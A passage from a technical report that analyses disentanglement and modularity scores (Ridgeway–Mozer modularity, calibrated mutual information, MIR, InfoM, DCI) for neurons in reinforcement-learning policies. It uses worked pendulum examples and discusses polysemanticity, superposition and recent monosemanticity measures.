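In the earlier table of three neurons and three independent behaviours, neuron 1 carries 0.80 bits about A, 0.70 about B and 0.05 about C. Its score is 1 − (0.70² + 0.05²)/(2 × 0.80²) = 0.62. Neurons 2 and 3 both carry mainly C and score 0.95 and 0.99, so the layer averages 0.85. Neuron 1's lower score shows that it mixes behaviours, which the gap did not show. The modularity score does not measure duplication, so neurons 2 and 3 score highly even though they are near-duplicates.

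If neuron 1 lost all its information about B, the average would rise to 0.98, even though the layer would then hardly encode B. Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that the average doesn't show whether every factor is well represented, so they use a separate explicitness score for that. Both scores were needed in their tests of a β-VAE, an image model in which the setting β controls how strongly training restricts the information in the code. As β increased, modularity improved but explicitness got worse.

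It is safer to implement the score from its formula, because two descriptions of it in words don't match the formula. Locatello and colleagues describe a squared difference between a dimension's highest and second-highest mutual information, but the formula they used includes every factor. Wang and colleagues describe a normalised variance over all behaviours except the neuron's best match, but the formula measures distance from 0 rather than from the mean. If a neuron had 0.5 bits of mutual information with every behaviour, the variance would be 0 and the neuron would get a perfect score, whereas the formula correctly gives it a score of 0.

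### The calibrated version

Wang and colleagues replace each entry in the sum with its calibrated value:

Mᵢ = 1 − Σₖ [I(zᵢ;Pₖ) − I(zᵢ;Pₖ;P\*)]² / [(K − 1) × I(zᵢ;P\*)²]

The brackets in this formula are placed correctly, unlike those in the earlier one. As with the mutual information gap, Wang and colleagues compute the lower bound, max(0, I(zᵢ;Pₖ) − I(Pₖ;P\*)), instead of the exact calibrated entry.

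Suppose a pendulum policy has two inspected neurons. The tree for neuron 1 splits into "clockwise" and "not clockwise", and the tree for neuron 2 splits into "right" and "not right". The pool then has four factors. If each is true half the time, direction is independent of side, and the responses are steady, neuron 1 carries 1 bit about each of its own two paths and nothing about the other two. Its uncalibrated score is

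1 − (1² + 0² + 0²)/(3 × 1²) = 0.667.

Before calibration, the neuron loses a third of the score even though it follows a single property. Calibration reduces the entry for "not clockwise" to 0, as it does for the other path of any two-path tree, so the calibrated score is 1.

### How the score depends on the number of factors

Calibration removes less of the overlap in a larger tree. Consider a neuron with four equally common paths and a different steady response on each. It carries 0.811 bits about every path, and 0.689 bits remain for three of them after calibration. If the rest of the pool is unrelated to this neuron, its calibrated score is

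1 − 3 × 0.689² / [(K − 1) × 0.811²].

For the same neuron, the score is 0.28 if K is 4, 0.89 if K is 20 and 0.96 if K is 60. The unrelated behaviours add nothing to the sum, but each one increases the divisor K − 1, so the score rises as the pool grows. Adding unrelated behaviours also raises the score of a neuron that really does mix behaviours.

This makes scores hard to compare between networks. On the pendulum, the four-path neuron would score 0.85 in the NCP's pool of 15 factors and 0.89 in the fully connected network's pool of 21. If each of the 128 inspected neurons in the Decision Transformer had four paths, K would be 512 and the four-path neuron would score 0.996. The neurons' scores would then all fall in a very narrow range near 1.

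A larger tree raises the score by increasing K but lowers it by adding overlapping paths. The table shows the combined effect in a four-neuron layer where each neuron's own paths are equally common. Each neuron's response is steady within each of its paths, differs between them, and is unrelated to the other neurons' paths.

| Paths per tree | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
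| Calibrated score | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Every layer in the table has as little mixing as its trees allow, but only the layer with two-path trees gets the maximum score. Calibration removes all the overlap between a tree's paths only when the tree has two paths, and the formula counts the remaining overlap in larger trees as mixing. The score therefore favours architectures with small trees, such as the NCP.

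The fully connected network averages five paths per neuron on the pendulum, yet its reported score of 0.94 exceeds the 0.83 in the table. Two other effects could explain the higher score.

First, real paths are not equally common. Suppose a neuron with five paths spends 60% of its time on one and 10% on each of the others. Its calibrated score in a pool of 20 is 0.98, even though its responses are no cleaner. The common path has high entropy, so the neuron can carry a lot of information about it. Ruling that path out also removes more of the information about the others.

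The second effect is more troubling: noise can raise the score. Suppose the neuron with four paths gives the right response for the current path only 70% of the time, and otherwise gives one of the other three responses at random. It now carries 0.239 bits about each path. The bound subtracts the 0.123 bits that any two paths share, leaving 0.117 bits, which is less than half of the original entry. The clean neuron kept 85%. In a pool of 20, the noisy neuron therefore scores 0.96 and the clean one 0.89.

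If the response is right only 55% of the time, the neuron carries 0.106 bits about each path. This is less than the shared 0.123 bits, so the lower bound reduces every entry except the best match to 0 and wrongly gives the neuron a perfect score of 1. With the exact calibrated entry instead of the bound, the neuron that is right 70% of the time would score 0.86, slightly below the clean neuron.

### Silent neurons

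If a neuron's response never changes, its mutual information with every behaviour is 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. The pseudocode for the score in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (2021) has no check for this case. The modularity function in Latte, a software library for evaluating learned representations, has a threshold parameter that defaults to 10⁻¹².

Anyone computing the score has to decide which neurons count as silent, and whether to leave them out of the average or score them as 0 or 1. In a four-neuron layer with one silent neuron, scoring it as 0 limits the layer's score to 0.75, while scoring it as 1 gives the highest score to a neuron that does nothing. Leaving it out seems best, as long as the number of excluded neurons appears beside the score, because a layer with three silent neurons and one that carries only one behaviour would get a perfect score.

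Choosing the threshold is harder. A neuron that outputs only noise carries no information about any behaviour, but its estimated mutual information is slightly above 0, so a threshold of 10⁻¹² bits would not exclude it. With 20 bins and 20 independent behaviours, chance differences between the estimates would typically give it an uncalibrated score of about 0.6. More data wouldn't help, because the score depends on the ratios between the estimates, which all shrink together.

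Calibration makes this worse. With 10,000 independent observations, the average error is only 0.0014 bits. Two paths of one tree share at least ten times that much information. Paths from different trees probably also share more than 0.0014 bits, because a controller makes angle and velocity depend on each other. The bound would therefore reduce nearly every entry to 0, and the noise neuron would score close to 1.

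In the driving NCP, the tree for one of the eight neurons never splits, so that neuron has no identified behaviour. The network's reported average modularity score is 0.977. If Wang and colleagues included all eight neurons in that average, the scores add up to 7.82. The other seven neurons can contribute at most 7, so the neuron with no identified behaviour must have scored at least 0.82.

A better test for silence would use the baseline from the discussion of estimation error, which pairs a neuron's responses with behaviour labels from a different rollout. If the neuron's best entry is no higher than this baseline, there is no evidence that it carries any single behaviour in the pool. Such a neuron may still be useful. For example, the exclusive-or neuron carries no information about A or B separately, so it would count as silent in a pool of only those two behaviours.

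### Other ways to normalise the same table

Whittington and colleagues also wanted a score for whether each neuron carries one factor. Their mutual information ratio (MIR) divides a neuron's highest entry by the sum of all its entries:

rᵢ = I(zᵢ;P\*) / Σₖ I(zᵢ;Pₖ)

The sum includes P\* itself. They average r over the active neurons and rescale the result so that a neuron with equal information about all K factors scores 0:

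MIR = (average r − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

InfoM, the modularity measure from *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, first divides each entry by the factor's entropy and then follows the same steps. The paper uses this ratio instead of the gap between the two largest entries because the gap ignores all the smaller ones.

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its disentanglement part works as follows:

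1. Train a model to predict each factor from all the neurons together, and record how important each neuron is to each prediction.
2. For each neuron, divide its importance values by their total so that they sum to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares, on a scale where equal shares for all K factors give 1, and subtract it from 1.
4. Average the results, weighting each neuron by its share of the total importance.

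Locatello and colleagues also applied DCI's formula to a table of mutual information, so its result can be compared directly with the other scores. The table below compares the scores for the clean neuron with four equally common paths.

| Score | K = 4 | K = 20 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeway and Mozer, uncalibrated | 0 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Ridgeway and Mozer, calibrated | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
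| MIR and InfoM | 0 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DCI formula | 0 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

MIR and InfoM agree here because all four paths have the same entropy. The neuron's highest entry is a quarter of its total, so r = 0.25 for every K, and the score depends on K only through the rescaling. For K = 20, the score is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.21. It stays below 0.25 no matter how many unrelated behaviours are added.

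The two measures differ when some paths are more common than others. If a neuron spends 70% of its time on one path and 10% on each of three others, its MIR in a pool of 20 rises to 0.35. InfoM stays at 0.21, because the neuron still accounts for all of each path's entropy. InfoM therefore doesn't depend on how the neuron divides its time among its paths, as long as its responses are steady.

Small estimation errors can add up and lower the ratio. Suppose a neuron carries 0.8 bits about one behaviour and nothing about 59 others, but estimation error adds 0.027 bits to each of the other entries, as it could with slowly changing rollouts. The false entries total 1.59 bits, so r falls to 0.33 and the MIR to 0.32. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula gives 0.999 because it squares the entries, which makes small ones negligible. Whittington and colleagues note that their ratio looks low even when the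 factors are almost perfectly separated, and they don't propose it as a gold standard.

Squaring also understates real mixing. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend that a score change linearly with the property it measures. In a pool of two independent behaviours, a neuron that carries half as much information about the second as about the first scores 0.75 on Ridgeway and Mozer's measure and 0.33 on MIR. Neither measure is linear, and they err in opposite directions. If the estimation error is small, reporting both would show whether a high modularity score depends on squaring and a large pool.

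DCI handles some overlap without a calibration term because its prediction model uses all the neurons together. Suppose one neuron perfectly detects "forward fast" and another perfectly detects "forward slow". The first carries 0.42 bits about "forward slow", but a model that predicts "forward slow" can ignore it because the second neuron is enough. This doesn't help with paths of the same tree if only one neuron can predict them, so the neuron with four paths would be important for all four.

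Ridgeway and Mozer preferred their own score because DCI requires choices about the prediction model, such as the depth of its trees. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* also criticises DCI as slow to compute and highly sensitive to such settings. Still, InfoM and DCI's disentanglement part ranked the image models in that paper's experiments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The alternatives also deal with silent neurons. MIR leaves them out. InfoM excludes a continuous dimension if its range is less than a twentieth of the widest dimension's range. This cut-off could remove a policy neuron that matters but has a narrow range, and keep a noise neuron with a wide one. DCI's weighting avoids a cut-off, since a neuron that contributes little to any prediction has little effect on the average. Weighting would also work for the modularity score, using each neuron's best entry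 minus the baseline obtained from mismatched rollouts.

### Several neurons for one behaviour

These scores deliberately allow several neurons to carry the same factor. Whittington and colleagues point out that neurons can be duplicated without increasing activity, and that a factor may have more than one dimension. For example, a code for an animal's location needs at least as many dimensions as the space the animal is in.

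The model in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* has a similar need. Each dimension of its code can take only ten values, but some factors in the image data have up to 40, so it uses several dimensions for them. The paper uses twice as many dimensions as factors in every model. It prioritises modularity over compactness, as does *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024).

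Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position*, trained image models on short strings of two letters to test whether the models could combine letters and positions in new ways. They chose MIR because it does not penalise redundancy, and several neurons can extract the same property without preventing new combinations. They selected the models with the best trade-offs between accurate reconstruction and a high MIR, but these still did poorly on combinations of letter and position missing from training.

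This tolerance doesn't fully apply to policies, because the factors come from the neurons themselves and a duplicate neuron adds duplicate factors. Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron pendulum policy split on whether the pendulum turns clockwise. Each neuron then carries 1 bit about each of the four paths in the pool, and the uncalibrated score falls from 0.667 to 0.

Calibration restores the score to 1, but only because the trees have two paths. If two identical neurons each have four equally common paths and steady responses, K is 8 and six overlapping entries remain after calibration. Each neuron then scores 0.38, compared with 0.69 if the other neuron's paths were unrelated. Redundancy therefore still lowers the calibrated score in larger trees, although the property the score is meant to measure allows redundancy.

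Treating each tree as a single factor would remove the bias toward small trees and give the two identical neurons a calibrated score of 1. But, as with JEMMIG, it would also hide any mixing within a tree.

### Modularity of a network's wiring

In graph theory, modularity describes how strongly a network's connections form clusters. A common measure, Q, is the share of connections that fall within clusters minus the share expected if the same nodes were linked at random. For example, six neurons might form two groups of three, with every neuron connected to the other two in its group and one further connection between the groups. Six of the seven connections lie within a group, a share of 0.86. The expected share under random linking is 0.5, so Q is 0.36.

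This calculation uses only the connections, not the neurons' responses or the agent's behaviour. It applies to a division of the whole network, so a single neuron has no Q of its own. A fully connected network can have a perfect modularity score in Ridgeway and Mozer's sense if each inspected neuron carries one behaviour, and a network with clearly separate clusters can contain neurons that each mix several behaviours.

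*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) divides the layers of ordinary trained networks into clusters and finds that the clusters remain heavily entangled with one another. It then trains networks to have more separate clusters. This makes it easier to trace the parts involved in a computation, because there are fewer connections to search, but automated interpretability methods did not show that the clusters were clearly specialised. The NCP's sparse wiring is therefore not evidence that each of its command neurons carries only one behaviour.

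## How the scores treat a neuron that responds to several behaviours

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The three scores should be able to distinguish these two kinds of neuron in a policy. The simplest check is to apply all three to codes whose contents we know exactly.

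### Four codes for two behaviours

As before, A is true when the pendulum is to the right of upright and B is true when it turns clockwise. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, so these four cases are equally likely:

| Right (A) | Clockwise (B) | 2A + B | A + 2B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| yes | no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
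| yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A + 2B has a different response in every case, as does 2A + B, so both carry 1 bit about each behaviour. A + B and A − B carry half a bit about each.

The tree for 2A + B splits on the angle and then on the velocity, which gives one leaf for each case. The response is constant within each leaf, so the variance is 0. The other neurons also depend only on A and B, and their variance is 0 for the same reason.

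For the other two scores, the pool contains only A and B. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, and K − 1 = 1. With two neurons, the gap for a behaviour is the difference between their entries. A neuron's modularity is 1 minus the squared ratio of its smaller entry to its larger one.

| Responses | z₁ on A, B | z₂ on A, B | Variance | Uncalibrated gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = A, z₂ = B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)]/2 = 1 | 1 − 0²/1² = 1 for both |
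| z₁ = 2A + B, z₂ = 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)]/2 = 1 | 1 − 1²/1² = 0 for z₁; z₂ left out |
| z₁ = 2A + B, z₂ = A + 2B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | [(1 − 1) + (1 − 1)]/2 = 0 | 1 − 1²/1² = 0 for both |
| z₁ = A + B, z₂ = A − B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | [(0.5 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.5)]/2 = 0 | 1 − 0.5²/0.5² = 0 for both |

The variance column counts the silent neuron as 0, although the formula gives 0/0 for it. Variance doesn't distinguish between any of the codes. The mutual information gap is the same for 2A + B beside a silent neuron as for the tidy code, so only the modularity score detects the mixing. Even that depends on leaving out the silent neuron, because counting it as 1 would raise the layer's average to 0.5.

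Calibration with the lower bound doesn't change the modularity column, because A and B share no information. The exact correction would change the score for A + B. If A is known, the sum determines B, so the exact calibrated entry is 1 bit and the score is 1 − 1²/0.5² = −3, well below the intended range of 0 to 1.

### Scoring the mixed neuron against its own tree

In Wang and colleagues' procedure, nobody supplies A and B as labels. The factors come from the trees, and this changes the result.

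In the earlier layer with z₁ = 2A + B and a silent z₂, the tree for z₁ has four leaves: left and anticlockwise, left and clockwise, right and anticlockwise, and right and clockwise. If the silent neuron's empty path is excluded, these four leaves make up the whole pool. Each leaf is true a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits, all of which z₁ carries. The variance is still 0, and the gap is still (0.81 − 0)/0.81 = 1 for every factor.

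The calibrated modularity score rises from 0 to 0.28. It would be 0.94 in a pool of 39 factors, the size of the HalfCheetah NCP's pool, if the other factors were unrelated to this neuron. The clean neuron with four equally common paths gets exactly the same scores, so the scores don't distinguish the two neurons. The tree has turned the mixture of two behaviours into four separate behaviours, and the pool has no factor for "right" or "clockwise" alone that could reveal the mixing.

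Other neurons might supply those factors. If the layer also has a neuron that outputs A and one that outputs B, their trees add "right", "left", "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" to the pool, so K is 8. The best match for 2A + B is now "right" (or "clockwise", which ties with it). After calibration, the entry for "left" is 0, the entries for the two directions are 1 bit each, and each of the four combinations keeps 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits. The score is

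1 − (2 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²)/(7 × 1²) = 0.57.

In a pool of 39 factors, with the remaining factors unrelated, the modularity score would be 0.92. A neuron that fully encodes two independent behaviours can therefore still have a high modularity score in a large pool.

The opposite error also occurs, as with a neuron that responds only when the pendulum is to the right and turning clockwise. This neuron carries 0.31 bits about A and 0.31 bits about B, so its modularity against those two labels is 0. Its own tree has three leaves: left; right and anticlockwise; and right and clockwise. The last leaf matches the response perfectly, and calibration reduces the entries for the other two to 0, so the neuron's modularity against its own tree is 1.

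Which score is right depends on what we count as a single behaviour. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. The paper therefore compares how selectivity changes across populations of neurons, rather than treating the two terms as fixed formal definitions. Similarly, the HalfCheetah neuron with leaves named "early touchdown" and "forward flipping" could be responding to two different failures or to one condition, such as a loss of balance.

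### Superposition: more features than neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more useful features than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct features of varying importance. In one experiment, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

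Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features interfere with each other, but if they are rarely present together, the interference is rare too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each present with probability p, and one neuron outputs f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear readout treats 1 as f₁ alone, −1 as f₂ alone and 0 as neither, so it is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². The expected squared error, summed over both features, is then 2p². A neuron that stores only f₁, with a readout that always assumes f₂ is absent, has an error of p. The shared neuron therefore has the smaller error if p is below 1/2.

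For behaviours that are each true a tenth of the time, the error is 0.02 if they share a neuron and 0.1 if one is dropped, so sharing is clearly better. For A and B, which are each true half the time, both errors are 0.5 and sharing gains nothing. The threshold also depends on the readout. If the readout for the dropped behaviour guesses its average instead of 0, its error falls to p(1 − p), and the shared neuron, with its readout unchanged, is better only if p is below 1/3.

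Behaviours that never occur together can share a neuron without interference. For example, a neuron in a driving policy could respond positively during "recover from the right" and negatively during "recover from the left". We would probably say this neuron tracks one signed quantity, the car's sideways deviation, and would hesitate to call it polysemantic.

### A mixed response does not imply superposition

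The codes for A and B show that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. In a linear code, each feature has a direction, which lists how strongly each neuron responds to that feature. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition in which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and one readout can still recover them. The table applies this definition to the four codes. The overlap is the inner product of the two directions, and the last column gives the share of each behaviour's variance that the best linear readout can recover.

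| Responses | Direction of A | Direction of B | Overlap | Linear readout recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = A, z₂ = B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | all of both |
| z₁ = 2A + B, z₂ = 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 80% of A, 20% of B |
| z₁ = 2A + B, z₂ = A + 2B | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | all of both |
| z₁ = A + B, z₂ = A − B | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | all of both |

The sum and difference are not in superposition, because their directions are at right angles. They are the tidy code rotated by 45° and stretched, and the next layer can undo both changes. When z₁ = 2A + B and z₂ = A + 2B, the directions overlap, but the next layer can still compute A as (2z₁ − z₂)/3 and B as (2z₂ − z₁)/3. Only the layer with the silent neuron makes B hard to read. The modularity score is 0 for all three mixed codes, so it detects mixing but does not measure how much the mixing matters to the rest of the network.

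A rotation can change the scores from 1 to 0 without losing information, so looking at individual neurons needs a justification. Elhage and colleagues say a representation has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as an activation function applied to each neuron separately, makes the neurons different from other directions. The tanh layer of the fully connected policy has one. Elhage and colleagues list a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, as a representation without one. The 128 responses that Wang and colleagues took from the Decision Transformer come from its last hidden state, which is the end of that stream or a rescaled copy of it. Scores for individual dimensions of that state may therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

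### Mixed selectivity: when the action needs a mixture

Neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity. Whittington and colleagues cite 2013 work by Rigotti and colleagues on prefrontal cortex neurons that appear to have it. One explanation is that mixing makes the next readout easier, as the pendulum illustrates.

When the pendulum is near upright, a sensible controller pushes against a fall. If the pendulum is on the left and falling further left, the torque should be clockwise, say +1. If it is on the right and falling further right, the torque should be −1. In the other two cases, the pendulum is already returning to upright, and the torque can be 0. This rule equals 1 − (A + B), so a single neuron that outputs A + B is enough to compute the torque, although its modularity is 0.

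Other rules require a neuron that combines the behaviours nonlinearly. Suppose the torque should be −1 when the pendulum falls to the right and 0 in the other three cases. No weighted sum of A and B can do this, because if the sum is 0 when neither is true and 0 when either is true alone, it must also be 0 when both are true. A neuron that responds only to "right and clockwise" produces the correct torque with a weight of −1. Such neurons increase the number of rules that a linear output can implement.

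Whittington and colleagues' experiments suggest that a layer's position also matters. They trained networks with five hidden layers under their constraints of non-negative responses and low activity. When the inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, early layers mixed the factors and later layers separated them. The layers that Wang and colleagues inspect are also close to the output, but they may not separate the factors as cleanly, because the tasks differ. Each factor could be recovered from the targets in Whittington and colleagues' experiments, while the pendulum's only target is one torque, which doesn't require the angle and velocity to be available separately.

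### Which reason applies to four to ten neurons?

A shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain why neurons in the pendulum network mix variables. The pendulum's state has two variables, angle and velocity, and the inspected layer has four neurons, so each variable could have its own neuron. Yet mixing is common in the trees that Wang and colleagues print. The counts below are this report's own tally of the neurons whose trees use both variables.

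| Architecture | Neurons using both variables, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3 |
| GRU | 4 |
| LSTM | 4 |
| ODE-RNN | 4 |
| CfC | 0 |
| NCP | 2 |

In total, 17 of the 24 neurons combine the two variables. These trees come from one trained network per architecture, so the differences between rows could be due to chance. But the overall pattern better fits the second explanation, that the torque depends on angle and velocity together and the neurons compute parts of that combination.

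"Polysemantic" may be too strong a word for these neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) applies it most confidently to neurons that combine independent features which do not interact in the process that generates the data. Angle and velocity do interact, because gravity changes the velocity by an amount that depends on the angle. A neuron that adds them may measure something physically meaningful, such as how close the pendulum is to falling.

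Superposition is more plausible for HalfCheetah, which has 17 state variables and ten inspected neurons. But joint angles and velocities are dense, meaning they are rarely 0, and the toy networks dropped dense features instead of superposing them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* similarly finds that many features are either ignored or given a full dimension, depending on their importance. The layer also feeds only six outputs, so it doesn't need to pass on all 17 variables. Superposition could still help with occasional behaviours such as recovering from a stumble, but if these take up less than a tenth of the time steps, they cannot have a leaf of their own and the scores would not reflect them.

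A third possible reason that a neuron responds to several behaviours is chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that the initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with enough room for every feature. Training the same policy from several random starting points would help distinguish chance from the other reasons, because a mixture that the task requires should recur in most runs, whereas accidental mixtures should differ between runs.

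### One continuous quantity across several leaves

Some neurons appear to mix behaviours because a tree has split one continuous quantity into pieces. Command neuron 7 in the HalfCheetah NCP, described by Wang and colleagues, is a likely example. Its periodic response follows the phases of the gait. Its tree uses back thigh position and front shin velocity to separate stance from flight, and its outermost branches handle lift-off and touchdown.

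In an idealised version, the neuron's response rises evenly from 0 to 1 over each gait cycle, and the tree divides the cycle into four equal quarters. The neuron carries 0.81 bits about each quarter, just as 2A + B does about each of its four leaves, so the two neurons have the same gap and modularity. The first neuron's variance is 1/(12 × 4²) = 0.005, whereas the variance of 2A + B is 0. The neuron that follows one quantity therefore scores slightly worse overall than the neuron that encodes two unrelated behaviours.

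The result is even worse for the code that Ridgeway and Mozer recommend for angles, in which one neuron outputs the sine of the phase and another outputs the cosine. The sine is positive in the first two quarters of the cycle and negative in the last two, and its size doesn't distinguish the two quarters in each half. It therefore carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about each quarter, and so does the cosine. All eight entries are equal, so the uncalibrated gap and modularity are both 0.

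For the same two neurons, both scores become 1 if we replace the four quarters with two overlapping labels, "the sine is positive" and "the cosine is positive", each true for half the cycle. The sine neuron then carries 1 bit about the first label and nothing about the second, and the cosine neuron does the reverse.

Three checks can help to separate a continuous code from a polysemantic one:

- **The order of responses over time.** A phase neuron moves through its four leaves in order, apart from the jump when a new cycle begins. When the pendulum swings clockwise over the top from left to right, 2A + B goes from 1 to 3 and skips 2. A recurrent neuron may need a few steps to change its response, so the check should ignore values that it only passes through briefly.
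- **Variation within a leaf.** The response of a phase neuron keeps following the phase inside each leaf. The response of 2A + B is flat there.
- **The shape of the response over the state space.** If a neuron follows the angle alone, its response doesn't change when only the velocity does. For a weighted sum of angle and velocity, lines of equal response run diagonally. The plots that Wang and colleagues made of average response against angle and velocity would show this.

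The shape matters because a neuron's response can be continuous and still depend on more than one variable. For example, a weighted sum of angle and velocity rises smoothly and may pass the checks on order and variation.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* questions assigning a concept to a whole neuron, and its title suggests using ranges of the neuron's response instead. For 2A + B, a single range works for A, which corresponds to responses from 2 to 3, but not for B, which corresponds to the separate levels 1 and 3. The paper's test for polysemantic neurons is loose. For each class in a data set, it selects the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 with the highest activations, and it counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is selected for more than one class. For a set of film reviews with two classes, the overlap exceeds 60%, compared with about 30% for random selections. But a neuron that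 is highly active for every input would be selected for both classes without carrying any information about the class.

### Recent measures of monosemantic neurons

Most work from 2025 and 2026 on measuring monosemantic neurons concerns large image and language models. It often uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a layer's responses as a longer list of rarely active features. Many of these measures need no labels because they compare the inputs that activate a neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides a neuron's example inputs into two clusters and measures how different the clusters are. A large difference suggests that the neuron responds to two concepts. In a user study, this measure agreed better with human judgements than one based on how much more coherent the examples become after clustering.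 *DUNE* (2026) applies a similar measure to the 30 examples that activate each unit most, and also uses the average similarity of all pairs of examples.

Scoring a policy's neurons on only their strongest examples would be a mistake. The response of a neuron that computes 2A + B reaches 3 only when the pendulum is to the right and turning clockwise, so its 30 strongest time steps would all show the same behaviour and the neuron would look perfectly coherent. Likewise, the strongest examples of a neuron that outputs f₁ − f₂ would contain only f₁, because its responses to f₂ are negative.

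The MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does not require choosing a fixed number of examples. It averages the similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the neuron. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, applies the score to the pendulum. Let the similarity of two time steps be 1 if they agree on both A and B, 0 if they agree on one and −1 if they agree on neither, and use the responses as weights. Then 2A + B scores 0.28, a neuron that outputs A scores 0.50, and one that responds only to "right and clockwise" scores 1. The score detects the mixing, but it is also higher for neurons that respond to a narrow range of states. The neuron that outputs only A loses points because B varies freely while A is true.

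Other measures compare responses between groups of inputs. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores a neuron by the share of its total activation energy that comes from the cluster of inputs in which it specialises. If energy means the squared response, 2A + B has energies of 0, 1, 4 and 9 in the four cases, so 9/14 or 64% comes from "right and clockwise". Subtracting 3 from every response would leave the information unchanged but assign the 64% to "left and anticlockwise". A policy neuron whose response can be negative would therefore need a fixed zero point for this score to be meaningful. The paper's method for choosing neurons is easier to apply to a policy network. It ranks neurons by the size of their weights and keeps the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance, which removes neurons that barely affect the output.

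*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) uses variance in almost the opposite way to Wang and colleagues. Its score measures how far a neuron's responses to one feature lie from its overall mean, on average, relative to its overall variance, and higher values count as more monosemantic. In the paper's tests, the score distinguished neurons that a separate probing method had identified as monosemantic from randomly selected ones. But it works best for rare features. For a neuron that outputs 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, the score equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of the time the feature is present. This is 9 for a feature present a tenth of the time, but only 1 for a feature present half the time. A neuron that ignores the feature also scores 1, so the score would be useless for a behaviour such as "turning clockwise".

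None of Wang and colleagues' scores is compared with chance, and such a comparison may be the most useful addition for policies. The Polysemanticity Index in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) has three components, which measure how well a neuron's strongest examples form separate clusters, how well those clusters match class labels, and how distinct the clusters are when described in words. The paper compares each component with its distribution on randomised data, so a neuron gets a high score only if its structure is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

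*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that requires neither concept labels nor a separate model to judge similarity, and tracks it during training. Similarity is easier to judge for a policy than for most image models, because the simulator records the state at every time step, and states can be compared directly once their variables are on a common scale. A similarity-based score still depends on the choice of scale, much as Wang and colleagues' scores depend on the trees.

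### Reading the whole matrix

Each score discards a different part of the evidence, so it is safer to start with the full matrix of mutual information, with a row for each neuron and a column for each behaviour. Whittington and colleagues print such matrices. For a shallow network without their constraints, information about six factors is spread across the matrix, and the colour scale goes up to 0.6. With the constraints, each neuron carries information mainly about one factor, and the scale goes up to 2.25.

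The matrix below shows four neurons and three labels for the pendulum, calculated from the four equally likely cases. The last column gives each neuron's calibrated modularity score.

| Response | A | B | A and B | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 2A + B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 1 only when A and B are both true | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| A + B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
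| Entropy of the behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | |

The layer's average modularity of 0.83 obscures one neuron that scores 0.38. Individual scores can also mislead. The A + B neuron scores 0.95 because its sum reaches 2 only when both behaviours are true, so it matches "A and B" perfectly. Its row shows that it also carries half a bit of information about each behaviour, but calibration removes most of this because each behaviour overlaps with "A and B".

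A practical procedure would be:

1. **Choose the behaviour labels without using the inspected neurons.** They could come from the agent's actions, a reference policy's decision tree or a list written by people. Use the same labels for every architecture, and include both broad labels, such as "clockwise", and narrow ones, such as "right and clockwise".
2. **Estimate the matrix and divide each entry by the behaviour's entropy.** Subtract the baseline from mismatched rollouts, so that noise does not look like information.
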